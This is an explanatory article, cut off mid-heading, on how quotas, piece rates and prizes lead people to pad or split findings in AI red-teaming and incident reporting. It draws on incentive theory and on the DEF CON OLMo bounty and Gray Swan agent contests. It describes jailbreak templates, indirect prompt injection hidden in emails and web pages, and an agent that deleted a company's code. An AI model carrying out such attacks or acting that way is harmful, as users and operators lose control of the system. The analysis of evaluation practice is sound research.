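# Gaming of quotas and targets in AI red-teaming and AI incident reporting

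## What is counted in red-teaming and incident reporting, and who sets the targets?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people to look for weaknesses in them, and companies, charities and public bodies record the harm these systems cause. Both activities produce counts, such as the number of weaknesses a team found last quarter or the number of harmful events a company reported last year. Managers, clients and regulators treat these counts as signs of effort or safety, and sometimes tie pay, contracts or penalties to them.

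Gaming a target means reaching the number without doing the work it is supposed to represent. People who need a high count can pad it with trivial, invalid or invented reports, or split one weakness into several reports, while those who need a low count can leave reports unwritten. Counts can also be wrong without gaming. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve channels for reporting AI problems and found that many researchers did not know which channels existed. Reports that go missing for this reason lower the count just as suppressed reports do.

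### Red-teaming, bug bounties and incident reports

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) write in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the US military used the term "red team" by the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. They quote the official US definition from a 2023 presidential order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and complain that it leaves open what to look for, who should look and how to report the results.

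*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes a hypothetical social media platform that wants to add a chatbot children are likely to use. Before launch, testers type in prompts that ask for pornographic material. They find that deliberate misspellings get past the filter, so the platform extends its list of prohibited prompts. Such testers may be employees, contractors or independent researchers.

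A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting valid weaknesses. Suppose a customer of an online shop changes one digit in the web address of her invoice, sees a stranger's invoice, and reports the problem. Her report is a finding, meaning one weakness as submitted, before the staff have checked it. If they confirm the problem, the shop pays her. Because anyone can send a report, the shop needs triage, a first sorting to pick out the reports worth a full review. If another customer has already reported the same weakness, her report is a duplicate. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for their AI products through Bugcrowd and HackerOne, two companies that handle such reports for others.

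Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong in use. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Their AI cases include a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three channels: organisations report because regulation requires it, individuals and groups report voluntarily, and journalists, watchdogs and members of the public report what they have seen.

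### Five words for what can go wrong

Longpre and colleagues define four of the terms below. Their list doesn't include "near miss", so that definition follows Wei and Heim. The example is an invented pharmacy chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose when a customer misspells a drug's name.

| Term | Meaning | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | The chatbot gives wrong doses for misspelled names |
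| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of safety engineers | The same defect, as a safety engineer would describe it |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of security professionals | The same defect, as a security tester would describe it |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A customer takes the dose and falls ill |
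| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A pharmacist spots the wrong dose in time |

The definitions of "hazard" and "vulnerability" are identical except for the profession that uses each term. An organisation that keeps separate registers of hazards and vulnerabilities can therefore, in good faith, enter the same defect in both and report it as two defects.

The line between an incident and a near miss is even less clear. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. Longpre and colleagues require actual harm, loss or a policy violation. On a strict reading, the pharmacy's chatbot violated policy when it gave a real customer a wrong dose, whether or not the pharmacist stepped in. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. A company could substantially change its annual total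 by choosing among these definitions, without filing a false report.

### One weakness, many counts

The choice of unit matters even more. In the pharmacy example, if a tester misspells fifty drug names in four ways each and all 200 prompts produce a dangerous dose, the tester has 200 successful prompts, one attack method (misspelling) and one flaw. If the pharmacy responds by adding a spelling corrector for prompts and a dose check for answers, it has made two fixes. A quarterly report could list any of these numbers as "issues found".

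Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge, human or automated, rates as having made the model misbehave:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose the tester sent 1,000 prompts and only the 200 misspelled ones worked, giving an attack success rate of 20%. If the tester replaces 400 of the failed prompts with more misspelled ones that also work, the rate rises to 60%, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. The rate also depends on the scale the judge uses to score answers. Ofcom describes a testing firm, ActiveFence, that has used a five-point scale with a separate mark for nonsensical answers, because such answers still show that the model failed to detect a dangerous prompt. An evaluator who counts nonsense as "safe" gets a lower rate from the same transcript.

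The best-known public set of red-team attacks has the same difficulty, because its size measures attempts and not distinct flaws. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) over eight months and released 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues note that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. Time pressure is enough to explain this repetition, though it resembles padding. Ofcom reports that Anthropic paid the workers $15 to $20 an hour, so they had no obvious reason to maximize the number of attacks.

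Incident totals depend on what counts as one incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the AI Incident Database's editors had handled more than 2,000 reports, while the database held slightly over 400 incidents. Several reports, mostly press articles, can describe one event, so "AI incidents" could have meant either figure. Because a single system can produce many harmful outputs, the editors also introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead lets a "series of events" count as one incident, according to beSpacific's reproduction of the definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). If a pharmacy's chatbot gave wrong doses every day for a month, that could be counted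 as one incident or thirty.

Merging reports can lose information, however, because a duplicate may add to what investigators know about an event even though it doesn't change the number of events. In the FAA's wildlife data, reports from air traffic staff added information to 7% of the records, all of them for events that someone else had also reported.

### Four ways to put force behind a number

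A count that nobody acts on gives little reason for gaming. What changes matters is a consequence, and the consequence can take four forms.

| Form | What follows from the number | Who counts | Whom they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | A person who files fewer than the minimum in a period risks a bad review or a lost contract | A manager or client | Employees and contractors |
| Piece rate | Each accepted report earns a fixed payment | The company that pays, or a bounty platform on its behalf | Outside researchers, sometimes contractors |
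| Ranking | A place in a published or internal list brings reputation or custom | A bounty platform or an independent evaluator | Outside researchers, or developers and their models |
| Legal duty with a penalty | Failure to report a specified event brings a sanction | The developer counts and the regulator checks | Developers and companies that use their systems |

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has used something close to a piece rate. According to Ofcom, it worked with HackerOne to test its image tools and chatbot, and rewarded expert hackers for each vulnerability they found instead of hiring a team at a fixed salary. Snap also settled much of what would count as a finding in advance by giving the hackers about a hundred descriptions of images to try to obtain. Bounties still create a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a report is valid saves money each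 time it rejects one.

Red-team results are a poor basis for ranking models because, as Ofcom points out, each exercise uses different attacks for different models. Benchmark tests give every model the same fixed prompts, so their results can be ranked. A benchmark that the industry group ML Commons released in trial form in 2024 had more than 43,000 prompts and gave each model a safety score. When a developer quotes attack success rates from two separate red-team exercises as if they were benchmark scores, the comparison reflects differences between the testers as much as differences between the models.

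Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim could name only two jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI: China, whose 2023 rules require providers to report "illegal content" to the government, and the European Union, whose AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). New York, where Wei and Heim found a reporting bill still pending, has since enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

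### Upward and downward pressure

Quotas, piece rates and rankings of researchers by accepted reports reward high counts, which tempts people to pad the count or split one finding into several. Rankings of models by attack success rate and bonuses for a year with few incidents reward low counts, which tempts people to look less hard or leave problems unreported. One organisation can have both pressures, with a red team that wants many findings and a product team that wants few.

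A legal duty to report incidents can by itself create incentives both for and against reporting. Failing to report carries a penalty, but a report may lead to a fine for the event it describes, which is a reason to decide that the event was not reportable. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of fines deters the people whose candour the learning depends on.

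Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe how measures become less reliable when people use them for control or decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and watched their link with inflation break down. His original version, repeated in Goodhart (2006), was that a pattern seen in statistics tends to break down when people try to use it to control something. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) notes that the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Campbell's law, formulated by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more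 it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

Goodhart's law implies that the number of findings stops tracking the number of flaws under a quota. Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself, since testers who must file ten reports a week may give up the slow search for one serious flaw. The kind of distortion depends on the unit used for the target. Soviet factories made the largest nails they could when their targets were by weight, and the smallest when their targets were by number.

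A well-known example of a downward target comes from English hospitals, which were under pressure in the 2000s to shorten emergency department waits. Thomas and Uminsky recount that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Officially, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, while in a survey 69% of patients said they were. The ambulance queues are clearly gaming, but the gap between the two percentages is weaker evidence of it, because patients and hospitals may measure the wait from different moments.

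### The missing evidence on quotas

Published accounts of how AI companies pay their testers describe time, headcount and bounties. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently for about $100 an hour, and that Meta brought in 350 people for Llama 2. These figures are from 2023, and none is a minimum number of findings.

That does not show that quotas are absent, because a quota would normally appear in a contract or a performance plan, and companies have little reason to publish either. Ofcom notes that no firm discloses the full operating costs of a red-team exercise. Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for disclosure, and only three of the six exercises they studied had led to public examples of harmful behaviour. Direct studies of numerical quotas inside AI laboratories appear to be scarce, and it is unclear whether any laboratory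 sets one for its red team, contractors or incident reporters. Claims about the effects of such quotas in AI work therefore have to rely on evidence from software security, workplace safety and other fields where people have counted reports for longer, and are only as strong as the analogy between those fields and AI.

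## Why does rewarding a count change what people report?

A piece rate or a quota changes which work is worth a tester's time. Suppose a tester spends 40 hours a week on the pharmacy chatbot. She needs 8 hours, on average, to find a new flaw, but only half an hour to find and write up a variant of a known flaw, such as another misspelled drug name.

### Paying by the report

Suppose the pharmacy pays $100 for each accepted report and always accepts a new flaw. A tester looking for new flaws then earns an average of $100 ÷ 8 = $12.50 an hour. In the same hour, the tester could write two variants and earn an average of $200 times their chance of acceptance. Variants pay better if the pharmacy accepts more than 6.25% of them, because $200 × 0.0625 = $12.50. Reviewers would have to reject 15 of every 16 variants to make both kinds of work pay the same.

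If reviewers accept one variant in four, a tester who spends a week writing variants submits 80 reports, has 20 accepted and earns $2,000, compared with $500 for the five new flaws found in a week of honest searching.

If the pharmacy pays $1,000 for a new flaw and still pays $100 for a variant, an hour of searching earns $125, and the break-even acceptance rate rises to 62.5%. (DEF CON, a hacker convention, has had bounties of $50 and $500, the same ratio.) But the higher payment works only while variants take half an hour. With a tool that cut the time to three minutes, the tester could write 20 an hour, and the break-even rate would fall back to 6.25%.

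### Requiring a minimum

A quota has a similar effect even when testers aren't paid per report. Suppose the tester earns a salary and wants to find as many new flaws as she can, but her manager requires a certain number of reports a week and counts variants towards that number.

| Weekly quota | New flaws | Variants | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
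| 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Each new flaw the tester forgoes frees 8 hours, enough for 16 variants, so the total rises by 15. A manager who looked only at the total would see output grow sixteenfold from the first row to the last, even though the number of new flaws fell from five to zero. The tester follows the counting rule she was given and doesn't lie, but the pharmacy still learns less about its chatbot.

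Real testers care about more than these sums. Some would refuse to file a variant they thought worthless, and others would invent reports, which takes even less time. Rejections can also hurt a tester's reputation. If each rejected variant cost the tester $10 in future work, the break-even at a flat $100 would rise from 6.25% to about 15%. Learning could favor either choice. A tester who tries many misspellings may stumble on a new flaw, but one who gives up the slow search never gets faster at it. The 8 hours is also only an average, and some weeks of searching produce nothing, so a tester who needs a steady income may prefer variants even when they pay slightly less.

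### Work that nobody can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out a general version of the tester's problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers by test scores, where teachers may drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covers. A bonus in such a job affects both how hard people work and what they focus on.

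Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a job with one measurable task and one unmeasurable task. For a tester, these could be filing reports and working out how dangerous each flaw is. They assume that the worker can move effort freely between the tasks, that she will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and that the job is worthless to the employer if she completely neglects the unmeasurable task.

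Under these assumptions, any bonus for reports makes an hour on reports worth more to her than an hour on anything else, so she spends all her hours on reports and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for reports makes her stop working on them. With a fixed wage, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she is willing to divide her time as the employer asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if she doesn't mind an uncertain income.

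The last assumption is a strong one, because a pile of variants usually has some value. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the measurement contains no random error, it reduces to:

best bonus per hour of counted work = V₁ − d × V₂

The best bonus for an extra hour of counted work is V₁ − dV₂, where V₁ is the value to the employer of that hour, V₂ is the value of another hour of uncounted work, and d is the hours of uncounted work the worker drops for each extra hour of counted work. Suppose an hour of reports is worth $100 to a pharmacy and an hour of careful analysis is worth $300. If each extra hour on reports displaces 15 minutes of analysis, the best bonus is $100 − 0.25 × $300 = $25. At 20 minutes it is zero, and beyond that the pharmacy would do better to discourage reports. If workers learn from writing reports and the analysis becomes easier, d is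 negative and the best bonus is more than $100. This learning effect therefore matters a great deal, and a company can't measure it from the number of reports.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should, where possible, put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A pharmacy could pay one person per report to look for variants of known flaws and pay another a salary to look for new flaws.

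The theory fits some facts about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word and its own reporters a fixed wage. They also note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. These patterns have other possible explanations, though, and they don't measure what happens to the neglected work.

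### Thresholds, ratchets and distorted output

Evidence on this question comes from the English health service. From 2001, the government published annual "star ratings" of hospitals and ambulance services, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) looked for three effects in this system that historians had documented in Soviet factories.

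The threshold effect is a crowding of results around the target. People below it try harder or adjust their figures, and people above it have a reason to do less. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times, and in such cases the recorded times spiked at eight minutes instead of showing the normal gradual decline. Under a quota of 20 reports, a tester who has 20 by Wednesday has little reason to file another, while a colleague with 18 on Friday afternoon has a strong reason to file two doubtful ones.

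A cluster at exactly 20 would not by itself prove gaming, since some people may have worked harder to reach that number. The ambulance evidence is more convincing because response times just over eight minutes seemed to have been changed to just under eight.

The ratchet effect arises when managers base the next target on the last result. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who said of Soviet industry that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". For a quota of 20, that means filing 21 reports but never 25. In the example above, a tester who once filed 35 reports and then had to do so every week would miss another new flaw each week. It is safest for her to withhold the extra reports, which leaves the flaws they describe unrepaired. Managers can avoid the ratchet by giving everyone the same fixed quota, but Bevan and Hood note that system-wide targets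 make the threshold effect worse.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that the target leaves out. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision as a result over two years, which is probably an underestimate. Similarly, a red team with a quota for new reports could neglect retesting repaired flaws.

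How much gaming occurs depends on the people being measured. Bevan and Hood describe four types. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, and "honest triers" neither advertise nor hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the organisation's aims but game the target when they have reason and opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to conceal what they do. Bevan and Hood worry that honest people will become reactive gamers once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They could not say how common each type was, because nobody systematically audited the figures, but in the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target.

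National auditors found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments looked deliberate, while others came from junior staff who followed established but incorrect procedures.

The targets also seem to have reduced waiting times. Official figures for March 2003 showed that almost no patients in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, quotes the health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach reduced waiting times. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported performance had improved dramatically, but said that nobody knew how much of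 the improvement was genuine and how much gaming had offset it.

### Experiments with unmet goals

Unlike hospital records, an experiment can show what people would have reported without a target. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates seven rounds of a word game in which they had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do their best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round they met it.

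Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. They put their unnamed workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so cheating seemed undetectable. But one extra round used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning whose it was.

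| | Do your best | Goal, no payment | Goal with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Claimed nine in rounds where they had made eight | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

Most students in every group were honest, but those with a goal overstated their results more often, mainly when they had nearly reached it. Students with a goal who overstated in some rounds and were truthful in others had made an average of 7.46 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.00 in those they reported truthfully. Students in the paid group could have taken extra money from their envelopes without claiming to have met the goal, but only one did, taking a single dollar.

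Students with a goal overstated significantly more than they understated, while those told to do their best did both about equally. Careless counting can't easily explain the first group's results, since it should produce about as many understatements as overstatements.

The evidence that a goal without money causes cheating is fairly thin. It rests on 10 of 44 students compared with 6 of 57, a difference that would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that money increased cheating.

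A tester with 19 reports and a quota of 20 is in much the same position as a student with eight words, with two important differences. A dictionary can settle whether a word is valid, but people can honestly disagree about whether a variant deserves its own report. The students also had every reason to think nobody would check their work, and Schweitzer and colleagues say goals may not significantly increase cheating where others can see the work and hold people to account.

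In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon used the same game to compare a target, a piece rate and a prize for ranking near the top. Their 158 students earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, $0.40 for each word, or $3.60 for each round in which they finished in roughly the top 15% of their session. Another student marked each workbook, and its owner could overrule the marks before claiming payment.

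Of the students with a target, 54% claimed too many words at least once, compared with 33% under the piece rate and 32% in the competition. The average student with a target claimed 4.34 words too many over the seven rounds, compared with 1.52 under the piece rate. All three groups produced about the same number of valid words, so the target did not detectably increase the work students did.

Cadsby and colleagues ran only one session for each payment scheme, so anything peculiar to one session could look like an effect of the scheme. The result also weakens a little when they leave out exaggerations that could not have earned a bonus. Still, it is reasonable evidence that more people exaggerate under a fixed target than under a piece rate that pays the same amount at nine words.

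A piece rate has a different weakness, which is that one person can make a large share of the false claims. One student made 38 of the 79 false claims in the piece-rate group (48%). Under a target, students gain nothing by exaggerating beyond the ninth word, but under a piece rate they are paid for every further claim. A company with a small salaried team might therefore reasonably worry more about quotas, while a bounty programme that anyone can join is at more risk from the occasional person who will send in as many bad reports as it will pay for.

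Both experiments lasted about an hour, but quotas usually recur every week or quarter. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes a 2014 experiment in which Welsh and Ordóñez studied a series of difficult goals and found that goals raised motivation and effort at first. The article also reports that people who pursue difficult goals often feel drained and find self-control harder, which would make a repeated quota riskier than a single one.

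### The dispute over goal-setting

These findings are part of a long argument about whether managers should set numerical goals at all. The case in favour rests mainly on work by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. Schweitzer and colleagues, who criticise goal-setting, acknowledge that Locke and Latham's 1990 review of nearly 400 studies firmly supported specific, difficult goals. People with such goals outperformed people told to do their best, on tasks ranging from solving anagrams to sewing and welding.

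Locke and Latham wrote in 2006 that performance rises steadily with the difficulty of a goal as long as people are committed to it, can reach it and have no conflicting goals. They recommended "learning goals" for complex work, where people have to discover how to do the task before trying to do more of it. They also listed ten pitfalls and proposed remedies. They recommended countering dishonesty with control systems, a chief executive who sets an ethical example, and the dismissal of offenders regardless of how much revenue they bring in.

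In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accepted that goals can raise performance but argued that the harm is more serious and more systematic than Locke and Latham had acknowledged. They compared goals to a prescription drug that needs a warning label, and considered the proposed remedies simple, often untested and too optimistic.

Some evidence is directly relevant to padding. Sears, the American retailer, required its car-repair staff to bring in $147 an hour, and the staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Workers at the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped bricks to meet a shipping target. In an experiment by Gilliland and Landis, people given difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. In another, by Staw and Boettger, students told to correct either the grammar or the content of a brochure were less likely to fix both than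 students told to do their best.

The company examples are weak evidence of how often goals do harm, because Ordóñez and colleagues chose firms where something had gone wrong and did not compare them with similar firms that had no such targets. The experiments are better evidence of causation, though they involved small tasks.

Locke and Latham replied in the same journal with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009). Their critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), repeating that goals have both benefits and systematic harms and calling for more research. Latham and Locke wrote again in *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (2009).

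The word-game experiment used one-minute rounds, which left almost no room for persistence, one of the main ways goals improve performance. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit weakened the link between goals and output. Because the design made harm much easier to detect than benefit, it can't show whether goals do more harm than good. It does support the narrower claim that some people with unmet goals will misreport, and Cadsby and colleagues found the same tendency to cheat close to the target.

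Locke and Latham's own conditions give reasons not to set a red team a high quota. Finding new flaws is complex work, for which they would recommend a learning goal, and requiring many reports conflicts with searching for new flaws. Their controls against dishonesty would not solve this problem. In the example at the start, the pharmacy learns of just as many new flaws with a quota of five reports as with no quota, but it learns of three fewer a week with a quota of 50, even if the tester is completely honest and the reviewers catch every false report.

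## How are AI red-teaming findings padded and split?

Some of the 38,961 attacks that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers came from people filling in a template. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a worker who asked the model for a word, beginning with a certain letter, that insults a group of people, then changed the group or the letter and asked again. With 20 groups and 26 letters, this one template would yield 520 attacks.

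The workers' pay gave them a reason to do this. Most of them earned a piece rate, although Ofcom gives their pay as $15 to $20 an hour. Anthropic found 307 of the 324 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At two sets an hour, that comes to $15 to $19. A worker who used a template to finish four sets an hour would have earned $30 to $38. The other 17 workers came from the freelance site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

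Ganguli and colleagues considered the template attacks low-quality and blamed the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by checking whether the hourly workers used fewer templates. They also do not report how many attacks used templates. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the collection, which could be because a few people had fast methods or because a few people liked the task and kept coming back.

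The study's conclusions about which models were hardest to attack held up after adjusting for differences between workers, so the padding apparently did them little harm. But the collection had gaps despite its size. Anthropic's staff found no examples of one kind of attack they knew to be successful, in which the model plays a malicious character.

Anthropic paid reviewers at least $20 an hour to read 1,000 of the transcripts in a follow-up task. Professionals who deal with harmful online content had advised against task quotas because quotas add stress to work that is already upsetting. An hourly wage also removes the reward for rushing.

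### The DEF CON bounty on OLMo

A bug bounty at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024 was a clearer case of mass-produced findings. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and prepared 200 reports, and that the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

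Participants had to show that OLMo fell short of its model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET, which published an account by one of the prize winners, gives the example of a claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One offensive answer doesn't contradict such a claim, so participants needed evidence that the model failed more often than the card said.

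Many of the hackers were used to software security, where one working attack can prove a vulnerability. They submitted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and often gave a single example. A panel of judges returned most reports at the first stage of review because the problem was not significant enough. Usually the report showed another instance of a kind of failure the panel already knew about.

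To keep these people interested, the panel created two tiers, paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Ten accepted jailbreaks paid as much as one systematic failure, so participants faced the same choice as the pharmacy's tester with her variants.

McGregor and colleagues write that the $50 tier "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. Anyone with a jailbreak then had to show that it worked more generally and try for the $500. Other kinds of single prompts could still earn $50.

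The size of the flood is unclear because McGregor and colleagues don't break down the 200 reports or the $7,400 by tier. The prize fund was still at risk, since 200 bounties of $50 would have emptied it.

Besides money, a setup error contributed. While reading the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they intended. When the filter caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier to find than they should have been, and many of the reports reflected this one defect.

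The rules allowed people to submit one jailbreak after another. A few submissions were more suspicious, because spot checks of the data contradicted the submitters' claims. McGregor and colleagues say they would bar such people from a commercial programme, although some may have honestly misread their results.

There is still a good argument for the small tier. One participant, a security engineer, began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them, but the $50 bounties kept him going. He was frustrated again when the tier stopped accepting jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the "greatest body of work". He earned $2,350 in all, and the remaining $350 equals seven $50 bounties.

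McGregor and colleagues believe that the contest's most productive participant would not have persisted without both the early payments and the later, higher standard. They can't know what he would have done otherwise, and he is only one person. If they are right, a few hundred dollars for minor findings kept him from leaving. They recommend paying mainly for systematic failures while still recognising single examples, within limits.

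The winner whose account CSET published reported, with eight example prompts, that OLMo would summarise laws that don't exist. A judge said the larger bounty required 20 unique prompts, so the winner added twelve, some made by changing the fictitious legal document in an earlier prompt. A tester paid per finding might have filed such variants separately. At $50 each, 20 accepted reports would have earned $1,000, twice the standard payment for one systematic failure. Together in one report, the prompts were evidence that the problem did not depend on particular wording, and the Allen Institute added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

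### How large competitions count successes

Prize competitions have since become much bigger. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people entered the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which the testing company Gray Swan ran with the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They attacked 22 AI agents (models that can use tools such as databases or payment systems) and tried to make them show 44 forbidden behaviours. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded and were counted as "breaks".

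A participant could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so rewording a successful attack on the same target earned nothing more. But participants could reuse the same wording on every other target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, describes groups of nearly identical attacks that shared a template with a slot for the forbidden request. One template worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on one model, 50% and 45% on two others, and 33% on each of two more. If those rates held for all 44 behaviours, the template could have earned a participant about 96 breaks across the five models.

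Those breaks would not be 96 different weaknesses, although a developer does learn something from each agent that a template defeats. The total of 62,000 breaks needs the same caution, because 22 models and 44 behaviours give only 968 combinations, with an average of about 64 breaks per combination.

Counting each combination once also puts a ceiling on the score. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top five participants had 924 breaks each, which is 21 × 44, so they had probably achieved every behaviour on all but one of the models. Speed decided the order among them, and first place on that leaderboard paid $2,000 while fifth paid $1,000. A participant who expected to reach the ceiling therefore had good reason to use whatever worked fastest rather than look for an unusual attack.

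Gray Swan put another $45,000 into pools that it divided among participants in proportion to their breaks. In a $15,000 pool with 3,000 breaks, each break was worth $5. Padding can't raise the organiser's costs under this rule, but it lets one participant take a larger share, leaving less for the others. Gray Swan had a stricter rule for a smaller set of prizes, which it awarded for cases where an agent refused a harmless request. Each participant's entries had to be "meaningfully distinct" from one another, regardless of the model or behaviour.

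*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The participants hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers removed duplicates by computing a hash of each attack, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. This removes only exact copies, so two attacks that differ by a comma both remain in the total.

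The organisers of both contests sharply reduced their collections of attacks when they built benchmarks. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. The organisers of the 2025 challenge used a stricter judge and then kept at most five for each combination, which left 4,700 of the 62,000. Most of the reduction may come from these limits, so it doesn't show that the other attacks were invalid.

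Other contests avoid the problem by deciding in advance what there is to find. In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box set 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) measured success by how many each player solved. Of 217 active players, 72 solved all 11. Such a score is very hard to pad. But the organisers built the weaknesses in themselves, so the score mostly measures the players' skill and reveals less about unknown flaws. Players could still surprise the organisers somewhat, because the organisers graded the outcome and accepted unplanned routes to the last solution.

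Organisers can also reward accuracy or originality. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by the share of each participant's submissions that succeed, then by time. Failed attempts carry no other penalty, so this discourages careless submissions only among people who expect a close finish. For a small contest at DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. Participants gain nothing from volume under this system, but it depends on the judges' taste and would be slow with thousands of entries.

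### Repetition in automated red-teaming

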